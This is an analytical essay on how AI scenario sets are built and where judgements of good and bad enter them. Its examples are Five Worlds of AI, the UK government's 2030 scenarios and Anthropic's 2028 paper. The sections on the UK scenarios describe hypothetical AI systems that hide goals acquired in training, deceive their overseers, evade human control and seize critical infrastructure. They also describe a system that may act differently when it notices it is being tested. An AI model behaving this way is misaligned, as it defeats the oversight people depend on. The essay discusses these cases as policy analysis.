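# Optimistic and pessimistic AI futures: how scenarios are framed and what the framing leaves out

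## How scenarios are built and where judgements of good and bad enter

An AI scenario is a structured account of one possible future for artificial intelligence. Governments, think tanks and AI companies publish scenarios in small groups, called scenario sets, that show a range of futures so that readers can check whether their plans would hold up in more than one. Herman Kahn introduced the scenario form in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, and planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made it a business method in the early 1970s. Computer scientists came to it late. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) found 59 papers from the previous decade that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. AI was the main subject of 21, all but one of which appeared in 2022 or later.

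In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of methods for thinking about the subject, Avin (2024) borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for the way extreme visions take up all the attention, but also finds plenty of more nuanced work. The common complaint that AI futures are only ever wonderful or terrible confuses valence with structure. Valence is whether people judge an outcome good or bad. A structural factor is a feature of a future that can be described without that judgement, such as how many firms build leading AI or how quickly hospitals adopt it. Two scenarios can differ in structure without either being the optimistic one, or share nearly all their structure and differ only in how well they end. Knowing how people build scenario sets helps to tell these cases apart.

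### What scenarios are for

In *Seven Sure-fire Ways to Do Scenario Planning Badly*, Ramirez, Lang and Peterson (2021) argue that people write a scenario for 2040 because looking at things from 2040 helps someone now, or in the coming weeks or months. Claiming to predict the future is one of their seven ways to do it badly. They also insist on keeping scenarios separate from strategy. Scenarios cover what might happen whatever the planner wants, while strategy is the planner's own choice, which the planner then tests against every scenario. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is meant for policy-makers who want to stress-test their policies in this way.

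A ministry's ten-year plan to retrain office workers may work if firms adopt AI gradually but fail if they do so in three years. Scenarios that specify the speed of adoption are therefore much more useful to the ministry than one in which AI turns out well, because that description doesn't show what would have to be true for the plan to work.

### The two-by-two grid

Kosow and Gaßner (2008), in *Methods of future and scenario analysis*, divide scenario building into phases. Planners decide what the scenarios will cover, identify the key factors, work out what forms each factor could take, and combine those forms into a few consistent scenarios. Using the finished scenarios is an optional last phase.

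Many practitioners use a grid to combine the forces that could shape the topic. They list these forces and rank them by importance and uncertainty. The two that rank highest on both are the critical uncertainties. Each becomes an axis showing the range of values the force could take, with the extremes as its poles. Crossing the two axes gives four corners, and the planners write a scenario for each. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* lists speed and flexibility among the technique's attractions.

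Some factors are important but not uncertain, so they belong in every scenario and not on the axes. Wack (1985) called them predetermined elements in *Scenarios*, his account of running Shell's scenario work. For example, if heavy monsoon rain hits the upper Ganges basin, something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, so every scenario for Rishikesh should include it.

Wack's first grid, which he drew up for Shell's French company, shows how the technique works and how it can disappoint. One axis was whether the supply of natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, would be large or small. The other was whether France would keep its oil regime, which favoured national companies and held down Shell's market share, or liberalise it to fit European Community policy. The four resulting scenarios were little help to decision-makers. Wack concluded that combining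 obvious uncertainties led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". He still thought such first-generation scenarios worth having, because studying them showed which outcomes were open and which were already settled.

The grid nevertheless became the dominant method. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) catalogued 23 techniques in eight categories and regretted that most practitioners did not know the grid was only one of them.

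### More than two factors

Two axes are very few for a subject like AI. Consider five factors with two values each:

- Capability, meaning what AI systems are able to do, grows fast or slowly.
- Adoption, meaning how widely and deeply people use AI, is broad or narrow.
- Control of the most capable AI is concentrated in a few hands or spread over many.
- Developers let anyone download and modify their models, or they restrict access.
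- AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend, a property researchers call alignment, or they do not.

Morphological analysis, the method used for the UK government's AI scenarios for 2030, covers all five uncertainties, whereas a grid covers only two. The planners list every combination of outcomes, remove the incoherent ones and choose their scenarios from the rest.

With *n* two-valued factors there are 2^*n* combinations. Five factors give 32, which a patient team can read through. Ten give 1,024, and at that point it is easier to check pairs of values. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair can combine in four ways, so the team has 180 pairings to examine. Each pairing appears in a quarter of the combinations, so ruling it out excludes those 256.

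Striking out combinations is a powerful step, but it is easy to get wrong because unfamiliar combinations can look impossible. For example, a single dominant company could give away its older models and keep the newest for itself, so freely downloadable models and concentrated control can coexist, even though they may seem to contradict each other.

If all 32 combinations are coherent, someone still has to leave out at least 27 of them, because Kosow and Gaßner say people can meaningfully tell apart only four or five scenarios. The method does not determine which ones to leave out.

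### What could happen and what people want

Foresight researchers separate exploratory scenarios, about what could happen, from normative ones, about what people want or fear. In *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), Börjeson and colleagues sorted scenario studies by whether the user asks what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target. Their scheme builds on an older division of futures into probable, possible and preferable.

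The separation is less clean than it looks. Kosow and Gaßner hold that scenarios are "always – at least implicitly – normative", since planners must decide at every stage what is relevant. Barnett and colleagues quote the foresight scholar Cynthia Selin, who calls scenarios "always selective and political". This is true. A team that includes surveillance among its factors, for example, has made a value judgement about what matters, but that doesn't mean its finished scenarios must line up from best to worst.

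The scenario-planning handbook *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* observes that what passes for scenario planning in companies is usually a best case, a worst case and a status quo, "Hardly how scenarios were intended to be used". Part of the problem is how planners label their axes. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, distinguished two readings of the same matrix, as a grid or as frames. In the handbook's illustration, the grid has poles like "yes" and "no", while the frames have poles like "darker" and "lighter". Yes-or-no poles easily lead to good, bad and status quo scenarios. Based on experience with the method, the handbook recommends making the two poles different in quality and describing each with three or four phrases instead of a single word. Ramirez, Lang and Peterson similarly criticise forecasters who run a model with high, medium and low inputs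 and call the results scenarios, because this changes only a parameter and leaves the model's assumptions unquestioned.

Many practitioners build scenarios in which things go well or badly. Kosow and Gaßner report on a review of European and global scenario studies, mostly on energy and the environment, which frequently found the same four types. Two differed in how much action people take. In the other two, outside circumstances develop badly ("Doom Monger") or well ("Carpe Diem").

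An optimistic scenario can also be useful. In 1972 Wack's team wrote one in which the supply of oil kept up with demand. They called it the "three-miracles" scenario because it required huge new reserves in every oil province at once, producer countries willing to deplete those reserves as fast as consumers wanted, and no war, accident or surge in demand that called for spare capacity. Many of Shell's managers had been planning for roughly this future, and the list of conditions showed them how much they were taking for granted.

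### Three kinds of axis

One way to test how much an axis involves judgements of good and bad is to imagine two people with opposed values who have the same full information about some future world. We can then ask whether they would agree on where that world falls on the axis, and whether they would agree on which end is better.

| Kind of axis | Do they agree where the world falls? | Do they agree which pole is better? | Example |
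|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | No | Yes, by definition | AI benefits society, or harms it |
| Loaded | Yes | Nearly always | AI systems pursue the intended goals, or do not |
| Neutral | Yes | No | Anyone can download leading models, or developers restrict access |

Evaluative axes are easy to find. A guide to the two-by-two grid by the practitioners' group FoAM uses happiness as a sample axis, running from "an ocean of tears" to "all smiles". Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a map of 26 AI futures, places each one by how much control humans keep and how much wellbeing results. Two readers could disagree about whether a world of idle comfort under benevolent machines rates high or low on wellbeing. Human control is closer to a loaded axis, because the same readers could agree on who was in control and most people would want it to be humans.

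An axis can change kind when someone chooses a measure for it. Happiness as recorded by an annual survey is a loaded axis, because both people can read off the number, even if one of them thinks it doesn't capture happiness. The classification also depends on whom one asks. For Shell's managers, both axes of Wack's French grid had a better pole, little gas on one and a liberal oil regime on the other, but the French national oil companies are unlikely to have agreed about the regime. If the two people can agree neither on where a world falls nor on which pole is better, as may happen with "strong" and "weak" regulation, the axis is probably too vague to use without a definition.

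An axis can belong in a scenario set even if it is loaded, meaning that everyone prefers the same end of it. Whether developers can align AI systems is a real uncertainty, and planners would be wrong to leave it out because everyone wants the same answer. Loaded axes also leave room for mixed scenarios. Only one combination has the preferred outcome on every axis, and only one has it on none. The other combinations are mixed, which makes two out of four in a two-by-two grid and 30 out of 32 with five two-way factors. If a set built this way contains only the best and worst combinations, someone selected these two and left out the rest.

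### Five places where valence can enter

Judgements of good and bad can enter a set of scenarios at five points: the choice of axis, the wording of its extremes, the selection of scenarios, the bundling of separate outcomes into one scenario, and the scenarios' endings and names.

Judgements of good and bad enter most visibly in the choice of axis. Planners who put happiness or benefit on an axis have sorted their futures into good and bad before writing them.

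Wording can also make one end of a neutral axis look better than the other. Suppose an axis runs from open to restricted access to AI models. Most readers will prefer the open end if the poles are called "shared knowledge" and "corporate secrecy", but the restricted end if they are called "uncontrolled spread" and "responsible stewardship". A sensible check is to ask whether a supporter of each pole would accept its label as fair.

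Selection matters because only four or five scenarios can be published. A team that has listed scenarios combining good and bad outcomes may still choose the extremes, which are easier to tell apart and remember.

Bundling, which is harder to spot, means making two factors move together across a set of scenarios, so that some of their combinations never appear. Kosow and Gaßner reprint summaries of four scenarios that the United Nations Environment Programme published in 2002. In "Sustainability first", fairer values and institutions arrive together with care for the environment. In "Policy first", governments fight poverty and pollution in one coordinated drive. In "Security first", the rich withdraw into protected enclaves amid environmental stress. None of the four summaries describes a society that shares its wealth evenly and wrecks its environment in the process, though one is logically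 possible. Tying together two factors that each have two possible values removes half of all combinations. Sometimes there is a good causal reason for this, which the scenario writers can state. If they give none, they most likely tied the factors together because good things seemed to belong with other good things.

Scenario builders write the ending and choose the name last. If the factors in a scenario are consistent with either a treaty or a war, an author who ends it with a treaty has added a judgement that doesn't follow from those factors. A name can describe what drives a scenario, as "Policy first" does, or express a verdict on it, as "Doom Monger" does. Wack later faulted his 1972 scenarios for lacking names of the first kind.

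### An example: Five Worlds of AI

In April 2023 the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak sketched five possible futures in *Five Worlds of AI*, a post on Aaronson's blog. They took the idea from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 had described five worlds corresponding to possible answers to open problems in complexity theory. Aaronson and Barak admitted that their worlds, unlike Impagliazzo's, did not rest on mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, and that the real future might be a mixture.

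The five worlds form a tree. If AI progress stalls, the world is "AI-Fizzle". If progress continues and civilisation remains recognisable, the world is either "Futurama" or "AI-Dystopia". If civilisation does not remain recognisable, self-improving AI systems either look after humanity, in "Singularia", or cause its extinction, in "Paperclipalypse".

The first two branchings are structural, but the one between Futurama and AI-Dystopia is evaluative by the test above, as Aaronson and Barak's own account shows. In both worlds, AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one. They write that the technical assumptions "are similar" and that "the upshot could hardly be more different". In Futurama, AI reduces poverty and does much more good than harm, while in AI-Dystopia the change is "markedly for the worse". They concede that some people might call a given future Futurama while others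 called the same future AI-Dystopia, much as people now disagree about whether modern industrial civilisation is a triumph or a disgrace.

The split between Singularia and Paperclipalypse, by contrast, carries a value judgement. People with opposed values could agree on whether the machines had killed everyone, and nearly all would prefer that this had not happened. But one commenter on the post, Isaac Grosof, objected that the fate of humans in particular mattered less to him than whether any beings, human or artificial, went on to lead fulfilling lives.

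Sorting scenarios by whether they are good or bad creates practical problems. The forecasting platform Metaculus later turned the essay into a question, *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), due to resolve in 2050. At one point the forecasts stood at 29.9% for Futurama and 26.3% for AI-Dystopia. These numbers are hard to interpret because two forecasters could expect exactly the same events and still bet on different worlds. Some futures also have no clear place among the five. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where the world of cyborgs was, Aaronson replied that it probably belonged under Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regarded such a life as "heaven, hell, or neither".

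The materials for a better branch are already in the essay. The description of AI-Dystopia mentions mass surveillance by governments and companies, heavy job losses that enrich a tiny elite, and the loss of people's ability to refuse or subvert orders. In a passage on regulation, Aaronson and Barak add that keeping Futurama from sliding into AI-Dystopia requires antitrust and open-science rules, so that power does not gather in a few corporations or governments. Each of these is a structural factor. Two of them, who controls leading AI and who receives the gains, are enough for a grid:

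| | Gains reach most people | Gains go to a small elite |
|---|---|---|
| **Many organisations control leading AI** | Close to Futurama | Cheap AI from many competing suppliers, falling wages, and most income going to owners of capital |
| **A few organisations control leading AI** | A few firms or a state provide generously for everyone and could stop at any time | Close to AI-Dystopia |

The original tree combined these two factors, which hid the two mixed worlds. The columns still imply a judgement of good and bad, since most people would rather see the gains spread widely. The rows are closer to neutral, because some people fear a handful of powerful controllers and others fear what many independent developers might do with dangerous systems. Adding surveillance and the power to refuse orders would give four factors and 16 combinations, of which Futurama and AI-Dystopia cover two.

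The grid also makes the policy advice easier to examine. Antitrust law, one of the remedies Aaronson and Barak propose, affects which row a country falls in. A country could apply it with complete success and still end up in the top right corner, where it would need taxes and transfers instead.

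## The UK government's scenarios for 2030

The UK's Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, has twice built AI scenarios to help officials test policies. It used factors like those that Aaronson and Barak did not separate out in their descriptions, such as who controls the leading systems and how widely people use them. The first set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025. The office worked fast so that the results could inform the AI safety summit that the UK hosted in November 2023, and it warned that it might have missed evidence or perspectives as a result. The second set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), came out in June 2026. Both concentrate on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

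In both sets, some axes have an end that nearly everyone would prefer, such as safe rather than unsafe AI, but others, such as the speed of progress, do not. The complaint that AI futures are always either optimistic or pessimistic is therefore only partly true of these scenarios. But the office left favourable futures out of the first set on purpose and included one in the second, and in 2026 it linked the most capable AI to the worst results.

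### From 32 combinations to five

More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed to the first edition. The work began with 27 uncertainties, including whether open models would keep up with closed ones and whether semiconductor supply chains would stay global. Staff grouped these into five critical uncertainties and gave each two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. The Government Office for Science called this "an unrealistically binary simplification" but accepted it to get a manageable number of scenarios, then put the detail back.

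To narrow down the 32 possible combinations, the team tested every outcome against every other, 40 pairings in all, and struck out any combination that looked implausible or incoherent. That left 13. The experts then voted, which helped the office settle on five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". Likelihood was not the criterion. Staff wrote the full narratives last and scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

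| Scenario (first edition) | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The scores are a poor guide to how pleasant each world is. AI Disrupts the Workforce gets a 5 for safety because the systems do what their operators expect, but firms use them to replace people. Unemployment and poverty rise, and the public becomes angry. The office concluded that officials must look beyond the control and misuse of AI systems. AI Disappoints gets a 1 for capability and investors pull out, but most jobs stay much the same.

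The office left some developments off the axes. It expected frontier models to keep improving for a few years and a handful of companies to stay at or near the front, so it assumed both to some extent in every scenario, much as Wack did with his predetermined elements. It put possible but unlikely events, such as a security breach that releases the leading company's models to everyone, in a separate list of "wildcards" for testing plans against shocks.

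### Why the first set has no favourable future

The Government Office for Science deliberately left out any scenario that was "largely benign or favourable", with good reason. The scenarios are "policy off", meaning they assume no new policy from the UK government. Officials test their own policies against each scenario, so the problem a policy is meant to address must still exist there. For example, the education ministry might want to know whether lessons on spotting fake videos would protect teenagers from disinformation. In a scenario where disinformation had already faded away, even useless lessons would appear to work. If the scenario attributed that change to an earlier government programme, the ministry would be testing its lessons on top of another policy that had already worked.

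Most of the experts also thought that AI would turn out well only if governments acted first. If they were right, a future with good results and no new policy is nearly incoherent, and morphological analysis is meant to exclude incoherent combinations. The office acknowledged that all five scenarios were challenging, and that it was implausible for a British government to do nothing until 2030. It also wrote a separate "vision of a positive AI future", with higher productivity, more personal public services and faster drug design, which officials could use for backcasting. In backcasting, planners choose a future they want and work back to the steps that would lead there.

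The first edition is therefore more like a set of difficult exam questions than a forecast, so it would be unfair to call it pessimistic.

The argument still doesn't quite justify leaving out every favourable future, because a plan can fail in a good future too. A hospital that prepared only for cyber-attacks and faulty diagnoses might lack the computers and trained staff to run excellent diagnostic software when it arrived. American and Chinese companies also build most of the technology, so AI could go well for Britain even without new British policy, because of what other people decided or by luck. The office itself warned against overstating the influence of any single government.

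A fairly pleasant world also seems to have been coherent in the experts' own judgment. The Government Office for Science published tables of the outcomes that the experts thought fitted together most strongly. They paired controlled access with high use, because large firms are good at getting a technology to a mass market, and with global cooperation, which is difficult when anyone can obtain the systems. They paired safety with high use, since people prefer systems that they know to be safe, and with cooperation, since safety is easier to assure when countries agree on how to do it. They also paired high use with cooperation.

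A world with controlled access, safe systems, wide use and cooperating governments combines four outcomes, which form six pairs. Five of these pairs appear in the experts' tables. The sixth, controlled access with safe systems, corresponds to their view that open access goes with less safe ones. None of the five published scenarios has this combination. The highest score for cooperation is a 3, in AI Disappoints, which scores 2 for use. The office's account of its method lists neither the 19 combinations it struck out nor the eight that failed to make the final five, so readers cannot tell at which stage it dropped this one. Cooperation on that scale would probably take some British policy, which may be reason enough to leave it out. In that case, the office excluded it under its rule about policy rather than because it was incoherent.

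### Six factors in the second edition

For the second edition, the Government Office for Science worked with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They kept the five uncertainties, renamed four and added a sixth. Labour displacement had been part of the "use" factor, but after comments from reviewers the office separated how widely people use AI from its effect on jobs. It also moved constraints, such as shortages of computing power, from the "access" factor to "capability".

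Six two-way factors would give 64 combinations, but the office describes the listing, the striking out and the vote only for the original set. The 2026 scenarios descend from that set. Staff rewrote all the narratives with the help of expert workshops and peer review, kept many of the themes of four scenarios, and put a new one in place of Unpredictable Advanced AI. The headings of the narratives give these scores:

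| Scenario (second edition) | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The written descriptions of the accompanying charts differ slightly in places, and Slow Burn scores 2 for access in an annex. Adding up the scores in a row would not give a meaningful total, because a high score is good on some measures and bad on others. A 5 for security means that AI systems act as intended, whereas a 5 for labour displacement means that they replace large numbers of workers.

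The Government Office for Science grouped the scenarios by the pace of progress, which slows in two, continues in two and takes off in one. The pairs are the best part of the set because capability stays the same within each pair while other things vary.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe AI's abilities in 2030 in almost the same way. AI writes nearly all code and works like a competent assistant on well-defined tasks, but it struggles to produce new insights or finish open-ended work. In Slow Burn, public opposition, legal liability and slow-moving organisations keep adoption low, and the economy gains very little from AI. In Open Frontier, businesses use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, and adapt them to their needs at minimal cost. Adoption rises to 3, and so does displacement. Users can also remove these models' safeguards, and criminals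 and hostile states launch frequent cyber-attacks that generally outpace the defences.

In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of the tasks that people can do remotely. In Augmented Growth, several American companies lead the market. Legal rules and shortages of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, firms use AI mainly to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Unemployment rises to recession levels and people spend less, which cancels almost all of the growth that AI was supposed to bring, and much of the profit leaves Britain.

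This second comparison would be more useful if fewer things changed at once. From Augmented Growth to Transformation Economy, distribution falls from 3 to 1, cooperation falls from 5 to 1 and displacement rises from 2 to 4. An official can't use the two scenarios to find out whether a more competitive market would save jobs, because no scenario in the set combines two dominant companies with a stable labour market.

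The office added the new scenario, Augmented Growth, to give "a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". Of the scenarios in both sets, it comes closest to a favourable future. Real wages grow at rates last seen in the 2000s and public services improve, but many workers can no longer do their jobs when the AI systems fail, and countries comply only partly with the new safety standards.

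The 2026 scenarios still exclude any intervention by the UK government, but Augmented Growth is hard to reconcile with that rule. In it, a group of allies that includes the EU and the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) has agreed on shared safety standards. The UK government has presumably joined that agreement, and it must also have transformed those public services. The experts behind the first edition had said that good outcomes would need policy, and the office's first good outcome seems to include some. Officials can still use the scenario, but anyone using it to test a proposal for an international safety agreement would start from a world that already has one.

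The Government Office for Science also toned down the names of two scenarios, changing AI Disappoints to Slow Burn and AI "Wild West" to Open Frontier. The new names mostly describe what happens instead of judging it. The office explained that AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively, and that the office had given more room to the opportunities open models would bring.

### Which axes have a better end

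By the test of two well-informed people with opposed values, three of the 2026 axes come out as neutral and three as loaded:

| Factor | Score of 1 | Score of 5 | Kind of axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows, and AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities | Neutral |
| Distribution and access | A few companies and countries monopolise frontier AI | Many compete, and everyone can afford the best systems | Neutral, with slanted wording |
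| Security | Systems often evade human control, and misuse is severe | Systems act as intended, and misuse is rarer and milder | Loaded |
| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but for certain tasks and with little autonomy | AI runs through business and daily life with wide autonomy | Neutral |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers | AI mainly replaces workers | Loaded |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Rivalry persists, but countries agree on standards | Loaded |

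The Government Office for Science's own conclusions support two of the neutral entries. In the first edition, it listed openness and the pace of change among the issues on which people disagree about the most favourable future. Open models may speed up innovation and weaken the largest companies, but they also let anyone adapt a powerful system. Faster progress brings the benefits sooner but gives regulators less time.

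The wording of the distribution axis favors wide distribution, because it describes the low end as a monopoly, which hardly anyone defends. Someone who wants to keep dangerous models out of circulation would describe that end differently, perhaps as a few accountable developers under close supervision. The first edition labeled the two ends "controlled access" and "open access", which both sides could probably have accepted.

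Labour displacement is the least clearly loaded of the loaded entries. Someone who wants machines to do the work and the state to share out the proceeds might choose high displacement. But few people would choose it as the scenarios describe it, with displaced workers taking lower wages or finding no work.

The definition of adoption changed between the editions. In the first, high use meant that businesses made attractive products and told people when these contained AI, and that both businesses and the government asked for the public's views. It also meant that people felt positive about AI, partly as a result. Low use meant that products were opaque and nobody listened to the public. Almost everyone would prefer the high end of that axis, so it was not neutral. For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science dropped disclosure and consultation, and the axis now covers only how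 far AI has spread and how much autonomy people give it. This is more neutral, because well-informed people could easily disagree about whether a country is better off when AI agents handle most of its business.

The office concedes that its six factors do not explicitly cover social effects such as loneliness and inequality, though the narratives touch on some of them. A scenario could therefore score well on every value-laden factor even if many people in it were lonely.

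On each of the three loaded axes, Take-Off has the worst possible score and Augmented Growth comes within a point of the best. Readers can therefore treat Take-Off as the pessimistic future and Augmented Growth as the optimistic one, with the other three scenarios in between. The office asks officials to judge for themselves which scenario is "best" for the UK or for their own objective, and whether people in another part of the world would prefer a different one.

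### What comes with the most capable AI

Take-Off is the only 2026 scenario with a capability score above 3. In it, AI systems take over AI research, and from 2029 the leading ones outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls access to them. The leading system has developed its own goals during training and hides them. The people in charge dismiss the warning signs, partly because they are racing China and partly because the system deceives them. By 2030, the system controls critical infrastructure. Economic growth returns to the levels of the post-war boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels.

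Anyone who uses the 2026 scenarios to think about extremely capable AI also has to think about AI that has escaped control. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, a news report by Global Government Forum (2026), described the scenarios as ranging from slower progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off with strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". This summarises the two ends of the range fairly, and it makes faster progress look the same as greater danger.

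The first edition had more variety at the highest level of capability. Two of its scenarios scored 5 for capability. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into autonomous agents that anyone can use. Access scores 5, but use scores only 2, because the breakthrough is recent and most organisations hold back, while start-ups and skilled individuals adopt the agents quickly. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a large company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence, a system that can complete almost any task without special training. Access scores 1, use 5 and safety 4. None of the office's 2026 scenarios combined top capability with high safety, or with wide access and low use.

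The Government Office for Science merged these two scenarios into Take-Off because both covered the risk of misaligned AI, even though their scores for access, safety and use were nearly opposite.

The safety score of 4 in Knife's Edge reflects only how things looked in 2030. The system had passed the agreed checks, but the evaluators could not tell whether it was behaving normally or had noticed that they were testing it. The Government Office for Science left open whether appearances were deceptive. In Take-Off, it decided that they were and lowered the score to 1.

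Scores cannot be compared directly between the two editions, because the Government Office for Science redefined the scales. Each score marks a place within the range that seemed plausible for 2030 at the time of writing, and that range had moved by the new edition. The office cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, of the length of software task that leading models can complete about half the time. This length rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. In the new edition, even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

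Comparing the scores directly would be misleading. AI "Wild West" scored 3 for capability, with systems that could make long, high-quality videos and write text that nobody could identify as machine-made. Its successor, Open Frontier, scores 1, although its systems are more capable: they write nearly all code and can run cyber campaigns lasting weeks. In an annex, the office nevertheless records that it lowered capability "from 3 to 1", as though the scale had stayed the same. The narratives are a safer basis for comparison, and they too show that the combinations have gone. By 2030 in Take-Off, notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models and the leading system is out of control.

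The Government Office for Science gives causal reasons for the combination it chose. It says that safety measures tend to lag behind capability, that the most capable systems need resources that favour the leading technology companies, and that such systems encourage arms races. These are reasonable expectations, but they are only tendencies, and the office itself adds that highly capable or insecure AI could push countries to cooperate. Because only one scenario covers the most capable AI, officials see only the case in which every tendency holds.

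Leaving out British policy does not require this either. Ministers in London probably have little influence over whether an American company manages to align its models. A future in which extremely capable AI does what its developers intend could also still be harmful. The AI Disrupts the Workforce scenario had the top safety score in the first edition, yet it still contained much for officials to worry about.

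### Does more capable AI mean more use?

The Government Office for Science generally assumes that higher capability drives higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. The scores fit this assumption loosely. The two scenarios with the lowest capability score 1 and 3 for adoption, and Take-Off scores lower for adoption than Transformation Economy. But every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more scores at least 4 for adoption.

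The second edition introduced the link between capability and use, even though its glossary has a rule that axes should "be independent of each other". The experts for the first edition did not pair capability with use when they named the outcomes that fitted together most strongly, and that edition's Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario combined the highest capability with a score of 2 for use.

The office admits that the assumption may fail. Its section on limitations says that high capability could coexist with low adoption if developers heavily restrict access, or if organisational, legal, regulatory and cultural barriers persist, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. An annex lists the conditions for the scenarios with high adoption and displacement. Investment in computing has to accelerate worldwide, and AI has to become much cheaper than employing a person for the same job.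 Neither regulation nor a public backlash can get in the way, the UK has to keep its access to foreign models, and organisations have to change how they work.

Wack's team attached the same kind of list to its "three-miracles" scenario. But here the list is in an annex, and no scenario shows what happens if the conditions aren't met while the models keep improving.

The conditions also have to be met quickly. Only about one in four British firms uses AI now. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the decisive capabilities arrive in 2029, and by 2030 most businesses use AI and unemployment is at or above recession levels. The office compares adoption in Augmented Growth to the spread of smartphones in the 2010s and calls the pace in the other two scenarios unprecedented.

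The five scenarios leave out UK policy, which makes rapid adoption easier to depict. The Government Office for Science notes that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust led to significant government intervention. Because the scenarios exclude such intervention, they omit one of the more likely things that could slow the spread of AI.

### The health department's three scenarios

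The Department of Health and Social Care has already used the framework, and the Government Office for Science has published its work as a case study. The department wanted to stress-test its existing strategies and find actions that would work in several futures. It treated high AI capability as a baseline because it saw the open questions as how the UK would deploy and govern advanced AI, and how much of the value the country would keep.

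The department then adapted the other factors to health and care. Access meant whether the system has the infrastructure and skills to deploy AI at scale. Security meant whether its rules can manage the risks without making the UK less competitive. Adoption covered how deeply AI enters services, and whether this builds British capability or locks the country into a supplier's platform. Cooperation included the choice between building AI and buying it.

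It selected Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to make the test harder. For each, it examined the effects on the health and care systems, patients, staff and equity. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector about whether the scenarios were credible and what they lacked.

Assuming high capability is defensible when the length of task that AI can complete has been doubling every few months. But dropping the two low-capability scenarios also drops every scenario with adoption below 4, because of how the office combined its factors. Slow adoption deserves its own test in healthcare. In both scenarios the department set aside, public attitudes deter some uses of AI in healthcare, while in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, many citizens already benefit from AI-driven diagnosis and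 personal care plans.

The department kept the depth of adoption as an open question, so the point may have come up in its interviews. But it would need a sixth scenario to plan for a future in which excellent medical AI exists and hospitals barely use it. It could combine the description of AI from Augmented Growth with the legal liability, public opposition and slow-moving organisations of Slow Burn. The office prints that description separately so that departments can build their own scenarios.

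## Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the policy paper *2028* in May 2026. It describes two possible futures, and the company campaigns for one of them. In the paper, decisions in Washington determine which future occurs, whereas the British scenarios leave out new policy from the UK government.

The paper is about the rivalry between the US and China. Training and running advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips. American and allied companies make the best ones, and US export controls limit their sale to China. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data but too few chips. It says they keep up by smuggling American chips or using them remotely in data centres abroad, and by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones, accessed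 through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If the US and its allies stop both practices, Anthropic thinks they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

### What separates the two worlds

Anthropic sees the contest on four fronts: which country builds the most capable models, which puts AI to use most effectively at home, which supplies the rest of the world, and which stays politically stable while AI changes its economy. It calls the last of these resilience, says that it will be important, and leaves it out of both scenarios. The others look like this in 2028:

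| | Commanding American lead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| **Most capable models** | US models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing | Chinese models are a few months behind |
| **Use at home** | Rapid American adoption helps drive unprecedented growth | China puts slightly weaker models to better use in its economy and armed forces |
| **Supply to the world** | Chinese firms compete only in a narrow group of autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
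| **Cyber security** | Defenders use AI to keep Chinese hackers out | Chinese military hackers get into critical infrastructure in most countries |

The US is supposed to secure a commanding lead by closing the loopholes in its chip controls, punishing and deterring distillation, and promoting exports of American AI. The neck-and-neck scenario follows if policymakers loosen the restrictions or fail to build on the existing lead.

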